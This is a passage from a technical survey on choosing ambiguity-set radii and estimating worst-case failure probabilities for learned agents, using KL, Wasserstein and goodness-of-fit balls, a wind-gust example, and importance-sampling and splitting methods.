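The bounds so far have taken the radius as given, although their values largely depend on it. With $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, increasing a KL radius from 0.005 to 0.15 raises the worst-case failure probability from $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$ to 0.017. An analyst can base the radius on recorded disturbances, rival models or records of the system's output. An analyst can also start from the required failure probability and find the largest radius at which the agent's worst-case failure probability still meets it.

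### Likelihood and goodness-of-fit radii

Lam and Qian (2017), in *Optimization-based Quantification of Simulation Input Uncertainty via Empirical Likelihood*, start from $n$ recorded values of a simulation input, such as single gusts. They allow any weights $w_i$ on the recorded values that satisfy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(n w_i) \;\le\; \frac{\chi^2_{1,\,0.95}}{2n}.$$

The left side is the reverse KL divergence between equal weights and the new ones. The constant on the right is 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The radius for 10,000 recorded gusts is therefore 0.00019.

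Their method first simulates episodes with gusts drawn from the record to estimate how much each recorded value contributes to failure. It then finds the weights in the ball that raise the failure probability most and simulates again with those weights. If the gusts in the example are independent, the upper limit is just under three times the estimate, or about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ when the estimate is $10^{-6}$.

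Lam and Qian guarantee only that, for a large enough record, the interval this ball gives covers the true value of one simulated output with about 95% confidence. The ball is not meant to contain the true gust distribution. Because the guarantee is for a single output, one degree of freedom is enough, but a second output needs its own optimisation. The guarantee is asymptotic, and 10,000 gusts may be too few for a failure this rare.

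A goodness-of-fit radius is meant to make the ambiguity set cover the distribution itself. The set contains every distribution that a statistical test on the record would not reject. Suppose an analyst sorts the 10,000 gusts into ten ranges and applies Pearson's chi-squared test. The 95% quantile with nine degrees of freedom is 16.9, so the chi-squared radius is $16.9/10{,}000 = 0.0017$. The corresponding KL radius is half as large, 0.00085.

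These radii are also approximations for large samples. Subramanyam and colleagues use Sanov's theorem, which limits how often observed frequencies stray far from the true ones, to obtain a guarantee for every sample size. For a disturbance with $k$ possible values, the KL radius behind their result is

$$\delta = \frac{k\log(n+1) + \log(1/\beta)}{n},$$

where $1-\beta$ is the confidence level. With ten ranges and 10,000 gusts this gives 0.0095, about eleven times the approximate radius.

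Sorting gusts into ranges discards how they are distributed within each range, which matters most for rare failures. If the top tenth of gusts were all 5 standard deviations strong and the others followed the nominal distribution, the counts in the ten ranges would look the same, but the controller would fail in about a fifth of episodes. The analyst therefore needs an assumption about the distribution within each range.

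An f-divergence ball, such as a KL ball, can contain a continuous true distribution only if the analyst first groups the data into ranges, smooths them or fits a continuous nominal model. The raw data give all their probability to $n$ points, and a forward KL ball around them contains only distributions that do the same, so it excludes every continuous distribution however long the record is. A reverse KL ball also excludes them, because the data give positive probability to points that have none under a continuous distribution. Subramanyam and colleagues warn that a ball around the raw data can exclude the true distribution while including pathological ones.

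### Radii for Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution can contain a continuous true distribution, since probability can move from each recorded point to the region around it. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, derived how fast the distance between the two distributions shrinks as the sample grows. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, derived explicit constants because applied scientists needed them. The table gives his bounds on the expected order-1 distance for a distribution inside a cube of side 1, where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. The last column follows from the bounds.

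| Dimension | Bound on the expected distance | Samples that ensure an expected distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.42/N^{1/2}$ | 590 |
| 3 | $3.72/N^{1/3}$ | 51,000 |
| 9 | $1.82/N^{1/9}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 100 | $1.98/N^{1/100}$ | about $10^{130}$ |

In more than two dimensions, the distance shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, because the samples have to fill the space before every point has one nearby. In nine dimensions, halving the distance takes 512 times as many samples.

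*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* turns a bound on the expected distance into a radius that holds with confidence $1-\beta$ by adding $\phi\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/(2N)}$ to account for an unlucky sample, where $\phi$ is the diameter of the region that contains all disturbances. Suppose every gust lies within 5 standard deviations of zero, so $\phi = 10$. For 10,000 gusts, the expected distance is at most 0.24 and the extra term is 0.12 at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.36. The ambiguity set then includes a distribution in which every gust has a mean of 0.36, and the controller fails in about 13% of episodes under that distribution. Most of the radius comes from conservative bounds in the proof, since for normal gusts the typical distance between 10,000 observations and the true distribution is only about 0.013.

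For whole trajectories, however, sharper constants would not help. In the 100-dimensional gust example, a new episode is typically a Euclidean distance of about 11 from the nearest of the 10,000 recorded episodes. Any transport plan from the recorded episodes to the true distribution must move mass at least that far on average, so a ball that contains the true distribution has a radius of about 11 or more. An order-1 radius of 4.75 is already enough to make every typical recorded episode fail, so the worst-case failure probability over such a ball is 1.

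Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2024), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, run into the same problem when they combine all the states over a time horizon into one long vector. Their alternative is a separate ball for each time step, which keeps the dimension low if disturbances are independent across steps. They list several reasons why their radius may still be too large, including that it ignores independence between components of the state. They also infer the states from noisy, partial measurements, and the resulting errors keep the radius above a minimum however many trajectories they collect.

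Another remedy is to build the ambiguity set over only the quantities that determine failure. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* plans for a drone with eight state variables but builds separate sets for its two-dimensional position and two-dimensional control input. Its case studies still use $10^8$ samples. In the gust example, failure depends only on the one-dimensional quantity $X$. If $X$ always lies between −10 and 10, $10^8$ recorded episodes give a 95% radius of 0.0073 and a worst-case failure probability of 0.004. But if the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$, those episodes would include about 100 failures, enough to estimate that probability directly to within about 20%.

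### What a record without failures can prove

The poor results above come partly from the particular balls and proofs, but there is also a limit that no ambiguity set can avoid. Suppose that a procedure takes $n$ independent recorded trajectories and constructs a set that contains the true distribution with confidence at least $1-\beta$, whatever that distribution is. Suppose also that, whenever none of the $n$ trajectories causes a failure, the worst-case failure probability over the set is at most $b$. Then

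$$b \;\ge\; 1-\beta^{1/n}.$$

To prove this, assume that $b$ is smaller and choose a number $p$ strictly between $b$ and $1-\beta^{1/n}$. Since the procedure must work for every truth, it must work for one with failure probability $p$. Under that truth, the probability of recording no failures is

$$(1-p)^n > \beta.$$

Each time this happens, the procedure returns a bound of at most $b$, which is less than $p$, so its set cannot contain the true distribution. The set therefore excludes the true distribution with probability greater than $\beta$, which contradicts the stated confidence.

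At 95% confidence, the limit is about $3/n$, because $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$. With 10,000 trajectories, the analyst cannot guarantee a bound below $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and certifying $10^{-6}$ takes about 3 million. Direct testing, in which the analyst counts failures, takes the same number. The number grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Reducing the allowed chance of a misleading record from 5% to one in a million raises it to 13.8 million.

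A reverse KL ball that allows probability on unrecorded trajectories can reach this limit exactly. If no recorded trajectory fails, the worst-case failure probability over the ball is $1-e^{-\delta}$, which equals $1-\beta^{1/n}$ when $\delta = \log(1/\beta)/n$. Lam and Qian's radius, $1.92/n$, would be too small here. If the true failure probability is $1.92/n$, a record has no failures about 15% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

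Recorded disturbances are still easier to reuse than direct tests of an agent. If the agent does not influence the wind, engineers can record it once and replay it in simulation against each new controller. They have to keep the recording out of training, though, because a controller tuned to those trajectories may do worse on new ones.

To get an upper limit below $3/n$, the analyst must rule out some distributions in advance. If gusts are independent across steps, the 10,000 gusts in the example, as many as in 100 episodes, give an upper limit of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Without that assumption, a limit this low takes about a million failure-free episodes. A single reverse KL ball over trajectories, with Lam and Qian's radius multiplied by 100, gives a much looser bound of 0.019.

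The record provides only weak evidence that the gusts are independent. A correlation of 0.001 between each pair of gusts nearly triples the failure probability, but it raises the variance of $X$ by only 10%, which is less than the standard error of that variance over 100 episodes. The case for independence therefore has to depend mainly on the physical argument.

### Rival models

When records are short, analysts often have several models that fit them about equally well, or several experts with different views. They can then choose the smallest radius at which the ball contains all these alternatives. Heinlein and colleagues did this for their 25 normal distributions.

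Suppose there are two alternatives to the nominal gust model. In one, every gust has mean 0.05. In the other, a breeze stays constant during each episode and varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their KL divergences from the nominal model are 0.125 and 0.153, so the smallest radius that includes both is 0.153, which gives a worst-case failure probability of 0.017. The breeze model is the more dangerous of the two, but its failure probability is only $3.9 \times 10^{-4}$.

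If one of the listed models is certainly right, the highest failure probability on the list, $3.9 \times 10^{-4}$, is the correct bound, and the ball only adds caution. The ball makes sense if the list is a sample of the errors the analyst fears and unlisted errors are probably no larger in KL divergence. That is a judgement about the environment, and it has no confidence level.

Moving the centre of the ball can reduce the radius. If the plausible mean gusts are 0 and 0.05, a nominal model with mean 0.025 needs a KL radius of 0.031 instead of 0.125. The nominal failure probability rises to $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, but the worst-case probability falls from 0.015 to 0.005.

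A list of models can miss any error that all the modelers share. If they all fitted light-tailed distributions to the same calm year, the spread between their models reflects only their fitting methods and gives no information about storms. In the example, the ball with radius 0.153 excludes both the stormy model, which has violent gusts in one episode in a thousand, and the constant-wind model, in which a single draw sets all 100 gusts. The bound of 0.017 happens to hold for the stormy model, where the failure probability is 0.001, but not for the constant-wind model, where it is 32%.

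### Calibration from output data

Sometimes engineers can record what a system does but not the disturbances that act on it. *Model Calibration via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Bai, Huang and Lam, 2021) uses ambiguity sets to approach a challenge of this kind posed by NASA's Langley Research Center. Contestants received time series recorded from a system, along with a simulator that could reproduce them. The simulator had four constants with unknown values and random inputs with an unknown distribution. The tasks included bounding the probability that a design would violate any of three requirements, and improving the design.

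Bai and colleagues reduced each time series to 12 numbers, the heights and frequencies of the main peaks in its Fourier transform. For each number $v$, they compared the cumulative distribution $F_v$ in the simulation with the recorded one $\hat F_v$, and required

$$\sup_x \big|F_v(x) - \hat F_v(x)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1.76}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{for } v = 1, \dots, 12.$$

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The constant 1.76 is its critical value at a level of $0.05/12$, so in a large sample the chance that any of the 12 tests rejects the true distribution is at most about 5%.

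They then sampled 1,000 candidate values of the four constants and 1,000 values of the random inputs. For each candidate, they used a linear program to check whether any weights on the inputs would make the simulated outputs pass all 12 tests. If so, the candidate was eligible. The worst-case failure probability is the highest that any eligible candidate can produce with weights that pass the tests.

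More summary numbers describe the output better, but each one adds a test and so raises the threshold for all of them. Bai and colleagues chose 12 as a compromise. The choice affects the size of the set but not the validity of the guarantee. The guarantee requires that the true input distribution have a bounded likelihood ratio to the sampling distribution, and that simulated inputs far outnumber the recorded outputs.

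| Design | Range of the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 to 0.82 |
| First redesign | 0 to 0.82 |
| Final design, with more data and narrower ranges for the constants | 0 to 0.26 |

The upper ends are high, and the lower end of zero means that the data never ruled out a failure probability of zero. Bai and colleagues describe the final result as a significant improvement in worst-case reliability. Some of the improvement may be due to the smaller ambiguity set, since they evaluated the baseline and final designs with different sets. They also found the worst case too conservative as a design objective, so their search took the lowest failure probability compatible with the data for each candidate and minimised the highest of these values.

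The method suits common failures much better than rare ones, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows the same absolute error in the tail as in the centre. Suppose an output fails when one of the 12 numbers exceeds a threshold, and no recorded output has failed. The test still allows a failure probability of $1.76/\sqrt{n}$. Bringing this below $10^{-6}$ would take about 3 trillion recorded outputs, compared with 3 million for direct counting.

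### The largest tolerable radius

If no radius is easy to justify, the analyst can find the largest radius at which the agent still meets its target. For an f-divergence ball, setting $q$ to the target in the two-number equation gives this radius directly.

For KL, $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ and a target of $10^{-5}$, this is $10^{-5}\log 10 - 0.9 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. A ball of that size allows the mean of $X$ to shift by 0.0053 standard deviations, which corresponds to a mean gust of 0.00053. The table shows the same calculation for other sets.

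| | Largest tolerable radius | Largest mean gust that the set then allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gust as the only error | – | 0.049 |
| Wasserstein, order infinity | 0.49 | 0.049 |
| Rényi, same limit at every order | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| Chi-squared | $8.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0009 |
| KL | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0005 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Total variation | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.000002 |
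| Wasserstein, order 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0000003 |

A KL radius of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ is hard to defend for wind gusts. Even an analyst who knew that gusts were independent and normal with standard deviation 1 would need about 14 million of them to estimate the mean as precisely as this radius requires, with 95% confidence. The ball also limits the correlation between each pair of gusts to 0.000075, and few people would claim to know the correlation that precisely. Such a radius is more plausible for a disturbance that engineers generate themselves, such as test noise from a well-checked random number generator.

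About 1,800 independent gusts, however, are enough to estimate the mean gust to within 0.046, and a physical argument might rule out a larger steady push. The difficult part is defending the Rényi limit at high orders.

The tolerable radius is most useful when reported with the divergences of some concrete errors. If an agent meets its target up to a KL radius of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, that number means little to most engineers, but they can judge whether the average gust might be off by 0.0005 standard deviations, the point at which the guarantee no longer holds.

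### Separate budgets for rare and common conditions

A single radius has to cover both small errors in ordinary conditions and the possibility that rare conditions occur. The KL radius of 5.0 needed to include the stormy model also allows very large errors in ordinary wind, and it gives a bound of 0.41.

Separate limits avoid this. Suppose that storms occur in at most a share $s$ of episodes, and that the distribution in other episodes lies in a ball with worst-case failure probability $q_c$. Even if every storm causes a failure,

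$$Q(A) \le q_c + s.$$

With a KL radius of 0.005 for ordinary wind and $s = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.0019, more than 200 times lower than the single-ball bound. Records of ordinary wind inform the radius, and about 3,000 independent episodes without a storm support the limit $s$ at 95% confidence. The $3/n$ limit still applies to $s$, so this approach cannot certify $10^{-6}$ from a short record unless the agent also survives nearly all storms.

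Caunhye and Alem (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling*, developed a set with separate limits for disaster planning. They divide historical scenarios into ordinary and rare ones. An f-divergence radius limits the error in the probabilities of the ordinary scenarios. The rare ones have a total probability $\gamma$, shared equally among them, which the planner obtains from a Poisson model of the number of rare events. If the record contains $r$ of them, and the Poisson mean is $\lambda$, they set

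$$\gamma = \frac{\lambda^r e^{-\lambda}}{r!}$$

and let $\lambda$ vary over a confidence interval. The largest possible $\gamma$ occurs at $\lambda = r$. It is 0.37 for one rare event and 0.27 for two.

In a case study with 18 years of Brazilian flood and landslide data, Caunhye and Alem report that their method led to better decisions than Wasserstein and f-divergence sets that treat all events alike. The result supports handling rare events separately, but their formula does not transfer well to failure probabilities. It treats the probability of counting exactly $r$ rare events as if it were the probability that the next scenario is rare. For a fixed $r$, the probability that the next scenario is rare should fall as the record gets longer, but the upper limit on $\gamma$ depends only on $r$.

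An assumption that keeps the method's ambiguity set from being empty also limits how rare the events can be. It allows only one ordinary scenario when there is one rare event, and at most 69 when there are ten. The method also covers only events that have happened at least once.

### Tuning the radius until the answer is acceptable

Many users tune the radius rather than derive it. According to *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, every earlier sampling-based planner with Wasserstein sets that its authors know of treats the size of the set as a tuning parameter. A common method is cross-validation, in which users solve the problem for several radii and keep the one that performs best on held-out data. Subramanyam and colleagues describe it as a response to theoretical radii that are larger than necessary.

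Choosing the radius with held-out data is reasonable when the goal is a decision with a low average loss, because that loss can be estimated from the held-out data. It does not work for certifying a bound on rare failures, because if the held-out data contain no failures, every radius passes, including zero. Boskos and colleagues also note that balls sized for a particular optimisation problem often contain the true distribution with low probability, so the guarantees may not extend to other problems solved with the same data.

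Tuning the radius to reach a required number is worse. For the KL ball, the worst-case failure probability rises continuously from $p_0$ to 1 as the radius grows, so for any target above $p_0$, some positive radius makes the agent pass. An analyst who picks the radius after seeing the result has shown only that $p_0$ is below the target, which was already clear without an ambiguity set. Switching to a discrepancy that gives a smaller upper bound at the same radius is no better, because it adds no evidence about the wind.

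Even well-founded methods can let an analyst shrink the set after seeing the bound. Bai and colleagues, for example, keep their threshold adjustable in case experts find the set too loose. Knowledge of the physical process can justify a smaller set, but disappointment with the bound does not. The simplest protection is to fix the discrepancy, the radius and the evidence for both before computing $p_0$. If the analyst later changes any of them, the report should give the old bound next to the new one and state what the analyst learned about the disturbances in the meantime.

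## Estimating the worst-case probability by simulation

The bound for an f-divergence ball requires only one number from simulation, the nominal failure probability $p_0$. The bound for a Wasserstein ball also requires the distance from each simulated episode to the failure set, which is much harder to obtain for a learned agent.

### Putting a confidence limit through the formula

The worst-case failure probability $q$ over an f-divergence ball increases with $p_0$, so a 95% upper confidence limit on $p_0$ gives a 95% upper confidence limit on $q$. If the radius also comes from data, and the resulting ball contains the true model with 95% confidence, the two error probabilities add up to at most 10%, so the final bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

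The benefit of estimating $p_0$ precisely depends on the ball. Each radius in the table is just large enough for the ball to include the model in which every gust has mean 0.01. Bounding $p_0$ above by $10^{-4}$ takes about 30,000 failure-free episodes, and bounding it by $10^{-6}$ takes about 3 million.

| | Bound if $p_0 \le 10^{-4}$ | Bound if $p_0 \le 10^{-6}$ | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
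| Total variation | 0.0400 | 0.0399 | none to speak of |
| KL | $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.6 times |
| Chi-squared | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 11 times |
| Rényi, same limit at every order | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 91 times |

Under KL, running 100 times as many episodes lowers the bound by a factor of only 2.6. Near $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, a 10% error in $p_0$ changes the KL bound by about 1.5%, so effort spent justifying a smaller radius usually tightens the bound more than effort spent on simulation.

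The learned policy for the Go2 robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) fails about once in 2,800 rollouts. If 28,000 rollouts produce ten failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on $p_0$ is $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$. With a KL radius of 0.005, this gives a bound of 0.0044 on the worst-case failure probability. Observing 100 failures in 280,000 rollouts lowers this bound to 0.0038.

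Using the estimate of $p_0$ instead of an upper limit makes the bound too low on average, because $q$ is a concave function of $p_0$. In a simulation of a million episodes of the gust example, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and the KL bound is then zero. Averaged over all outcomes, the computed bound is $5.8 \times 10^{-4}$, a third below the correct value.

### Reaching rare failures with fewer episodes

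Importance sampling draws disturbances from a proposal distribution $G$ that makes failures more common. It then weights each failure by $w(x)$, the nominal density divided by the proposal density:

$$\hat p_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}_A(x_i).$$

In the gust example, a good proposal gives every gust a mean of 0.4753, so that about half of all episodes fail. Estimating $p_0$ with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 540 episodes, compared with a hundred million without weighting.

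A poorly chosen proposal distribution can require more episodes than plain Monte Carlo. If the analyst keeps the mean at zero and doubles the variance of every gust, failures become about 390 times as common, but reaching the same precision takes about 5,000 times as many episodes as plain Monte Carlo. This happens because the weight of an episode is a product of 100 factors, one per gust, and modest variation in each factor compounds into very large variation in the product.

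A proposal can also miss some failures. Suppose the controller fails if the sum of the gusts is above 47.53 or below −47.53, so that $p_0$ is $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The proposal with mean 0.4753 practically never produces a sum below −47.53. The estimate settles at $10^{-6}$, and nothing in the sample suggests that half of the failure probability is missing. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports this problem in a test with three failure regions, where a method that adapted its proposal to the failures found so far missed the third region and gave biased estimates. Searching for failures can help the analyst build a proposal, provided that the proposal's density can be computed. Of the two search methods that Warner and colleagues applied to the truck, the one based on a diffusion model took more computation but found more varied and more likely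 failures.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of less rare conditional events (*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, 2026). The analyst ranks episodes by how close they come to failure, keeps those that pass a first level, and generates new episodes from them, either by restarting the simulator from a saved state or by slightly changing the disturbances. The analyst then repeats these steps with a higher level. In the gust example, the levels are $X = 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26$ and $4.75$. The probability of passing each level, given the one before, is about 0.1, and the product of the six probabilities is $10^{-6}$. With 1,000 independent episodes per level, the relative standard error is about 23%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 18 million episodes to match this. In practice, the error is larger because the new episodes resemble those they came from. An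 error of 23% in $p_0$ changes the KL bound by only about 3%.

How well splitting works depends on the ranking. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that earlier automatic methods of constructing rankings are ineffective when the failure depends on events happening at unlikely times, and proposes a ranking that takes timers into account. For a learned driving policy, distance to the nearest vehicle is an obvious ranking, but it gives little guidance towards failures in which the policy suddenly changes its behaviour. Using too few episodes per level can also make the estimate highly variable and substantially wrong, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025).

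### Confidence limits for weighted episodes

The usual binomial limits require each episode to count as 0 or 1, so they do not apply to weighted failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit that does. If no failure can have a weight above $W$, then with confidence $1-\beta$,

$$p_0 \;\le\; \hat p_0 + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \log(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,W\log(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)},$$

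where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. (Their theorem prints the last term under the square root, but the proof has it outside.)

To guarantee a value for $W$, they draw a share $\alpha$ of the samples from a region where a learned classifier predicts failures and the rest from the nominal model. The weight then cannot exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Failures that the classifier missed can still appear among the nominal samples, so the limit remains valid. In a test with a car that must brake behind another one, the gap between their limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the binomial limit.

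This faster convergence does not help much when failures are very rare. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about $17/n$, so certifying $10^{-6}$ takes at least 17 million episodes, compared with 3 million failure-free episodes under plain counting. The upper limit is much lower if the analyst can prove a smaller $W$. In the gust example with proposal mean 0.4753, every failure has $X > 4.753$, so its weight is below $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. Ten thousand episodes then give an upper limit of about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas the half-and-half mixture gives at least $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$. The smaller limit relies on knowing where all the failures are, which is rarely possible for a trained network. The worst-case bounds over the KL ball differ much less than the limits themselves. At radius 0.005, the two limits lead to bounds of $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ and $7.3 \times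 10^{-3}$.

### Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling

Over a Wasserstein ball, $q$ is the nominal probability of coming within some margin $u$ of failure, and the radius determines $u$. Unless the radius is tiny or the order is infinite, this event is much more common than failure. For the order-2 ball of radius 0.1 in the gust example, $q$ is $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$. About 3,500 plain episodes are enough to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%, if the analyst can compute the distance to failure for each one.

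Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling (DRIS), which Ahn and colleagues designed for order-2 balls, reduces the number of samples further. The nominal model is standard normal, and the failure set is convex and is a distance $r$ from the origin. After a rotation, the failure point nearest the origin lies on the first coordinate axis. In the gust example, that coordinate is $X$ and $r = 4.753$. The method has four steps.

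1. Draw $n$ values $Y_i$ from the standard exponential distribution, and draw all the other coordinates from the standard normal distribution. These random numbers stay fixed from here on.
2. For a trial margin $u$, let $c = r - u$, and set the first coordinate of each sample to $c + Y_i/c$. The weight of the sample is
$$L_i(u) = \frac{1}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{c^2}{2} - \frac{Y_i^2}{2c^2}\right).$$
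3. Compute the distance $d_i(u)$ from each sample to the failure set, and average $d_i(u)^2 L_i(u)$ over all $n$ samples, counting those with $d_i(u) > u$ as zero. Find the smallest $u$ at which this average exceeds $\delta^2$, and call it $\hat u$.
4. Estimate $q$ by averaging $L_i(\hat u)$ in the same way, again counting samples with $d_i(\hat u) > \hat u$ as zero.

Because the failure set is convex, every point within $u$ of it has a first coordinate of at least $c$, so the sampling distribution covers the whole enlarged set. The exponential distribution is a good choice because a normal tail beyond a high level $c$ falls off almost like an exponential with rate $c$.

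Using the same samples for every trial margin avoids new draws and reduces the error. If the samples happen to put too much weight near the edge of the enlarged set, they overstate the budget used at each margin. The search then stops at a smaller $\hat u$, which offsets the excess weight in the final average. In the variance formula, each sample's contribution carries a factor of $1 - d^2/u^2$, so samples at the edge contribute nothing. In the gust example, a relative error of 1% takes about 300 samples, compared with about 350,000 plain episodes.

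Ahn and colleagues prove that the method has vanishing relative error, meaning that for a fixed, large number of samples, the relative error tends to zero as the failure set moves away from the origin. In their tests with ten million samples, the 95% relative error for the wedge-shaped failure set falls from 0.16% at $r = 2$ to 0.04% at $r = 5$. The table compares DRIS with plain Monte Carlo and with exponential twisting, a standard form of importance sampling that shifts the mean of a normal model. A variance ratio of 100 means that a method has one hundredth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples. The portfolio rows cover large losses on options on five assets.

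| | $q$ | Margin $u$ | Variance ratio, twisting | Variance ratio, DRIS | Seconds: plain, twisting, DRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge, $r = 2$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.05 | 16 | 48 | 11, 144, 149 |
| Wedge, $r = 3$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.12 | 125 | 559 | 12, 151, 148 |
| Wedge, $r = 4$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.31 | 2,600 | 10,108 | 12, 144, 163 |
| Wedge, $r = 5$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.72 | 78,036 | 220,943 | 13, 112, 116 |
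| Portfolio, $r = 2$ | $1.05 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.2 | 3,615 | 5,269 | 7, 48, 53 |
| Portfolio, $r = 4$ | $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.0 | 145,230 | 227,647 | 7, 51, 51 |

(The margins here are square roots of the values that Ahn and colleagues print as $u$, which must be squared distances. Read as a distance, their value of 0.516 for the wedge at $r = 5$ would allow a transport cost of at most $u^2 q = 8.2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the budget is $\delta^2 = 10^{-6}$.)

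After accounting for its longer runtime, DRIS is about 25,000 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo for the wedge at $r = 5$, but only about four times as efficient at $r = 2$. It is only 1.3 to 4.6 times as efficient as exponential twisting across the table's cases. Most of the gain therefore comes from importance sampling in general, although twisting has no comparable guarantee for these problems.

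Few learned agents satisfy the assumptions. The failure set must be convex, so the average of any two failing disturbance trajectories must also fail. A drone that crashes in strong gusts from the left and in equally strong gusts from the right violates this, since the gusts average to calm air. A trained network may also violate it by failing in separate regions. The nominal model must be normal, or a transformation of a normal model that keeps the failure set convex. This rules out most models of other drivers' decisions. Ahn and colleagues expect the method to extend to other elliptical distributions but have not established how well it performs there.

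*Conditional Importance Sampling for Convex Rare-Event Sets* (Ahn and Zheng, 2023) gives an earlier version for order-1 balls. It handles a failure set that is a union of finitely many convex sets by sampling from a mixture with one component per set. This would work for the drone if its failures formed exactly two convex sets and the analyst knew both. An unknown third set could make the estimate too low, as with any proposal that misses a failure region.

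Ahn and Zheng estimated the probability that a traveller crosses a small road network before a very early deadline, using separate samples for the margin and for the final probability. With plain Monte Carlo for both, the relative error was 35%. Importance sampling for the final probability alone reduced it to 15%, and importance sampling for both reduced it to 0.8%, so the error depends heavily on how accurately the margin is estimated. Calculating distances took most of the computing time, because each sample required solving an optimisation problem. The robust estimate took about 540 seconds with 100,000 samples per stage, while an ordinary probability estimate with 100 million samples took about 70 seconds.

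### Distances for a black-box agent

When the agent is a black box, an analyst can search for a small change that makes a simulated episode fail. The smallest change found is usually larger than the true distance to failure, so the computed worst-case probability is too low. If every distance found is twice the true one, the effect is the same as halving the radius. In the gust example, this lowers the computed worst case for the order-1 ball of radius 0.1 from 0.039 to 0.021.

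The error can be much larger if the search misses nearby failures. If the controller also fails in tiny regions within 0.1 of every trajectory, the true worst-case probability is 1, but a search that finds only the main failure set still gives 0.039. A search that can miss failures therefore cannot certify that an agent meets a requirement, however many episodes it covers. It can still show that an agent does not meet one, because the true worst case is at least as high as the computed one, apart from sampling error.

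A certified bound requires that distances to failure are never overestimated. Let $H(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative when the agent fails, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle minus the required gap. Suppose $H$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so changing the disturbance by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $Ld$. An episode with margin $H(x) > 0$ is then at least $H(x)/L$ away from failure. In the gust example, the margin is 47.53 minus the sum of the gusts, and the smallest valid constant is 10, which gives the exact distance $4.753 - X$. A constant of 20 is also valid but halves every distance, which raises the order-1 bound to 0.071. A constant of 5 is invalid and gives a bound of 0.021, which is too low.

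Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use this idea in a safety filter, software that runs alongside a high-performance controller and decides when to switch to a cautious backup. Their key inequality is

$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P_0)\le\delta} Q(H<0) \;\le\; P_0(H \le L\delta).$$

An analyst therefore simulates only the nominal model but raises the failure threshold from 0 to $L\delta$, so every episode whose margin is at most $L\delta$ counts as a failure. The ordinary binomial limit applies because each episode counts as 0 or 1.

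The inequality holds for order infinity, where no probability mass moves further than $\delta$, but not for lower orders. The stormy wind model, for example, lies in the order-1 ball of radius 0.1 and has a failure probability of $10^{-3}$, while the right side of the inequality is $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

For a finite order $k$, the analyst can instead put the lower limit on distance into the dual bound. For every $u > 0$ and every $Q$ in the ball,

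$$Q(A) \;\le\; \left(\frac{\delta}{u}\right)^k + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\max\left\{0,\;1-\left(\frac{\max\{H(x),0\}}{L\,u}\right)^k\right\}\right].$$

The quantity being averaged lies between 0 and 1, so the limit of Dietrich and colleagues applies with $W = 1$ if the analyst fixes $u$ before simulating. For the order-2 ball of radius 0.1 in the gust example, with $u = 2.03$ and $L = 10$, simulating 100,000 nominal episodes typically gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.0035, close to the exact worst case of 0.0033.

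It is hard to find a valid $L$ that is small enough to be useful. The disturbance affects the state, the state affects the agent's next action, and small differences can grow at every step. If an analyst can prove only that each step amplifies a difference by at most a factor of 1.1, the bound on the amplification over 100 steps is nearly 14,000, and every episode may count as a failure under the raised threshold. If the agent switches abruptly between actions, there may be no finite $L$.

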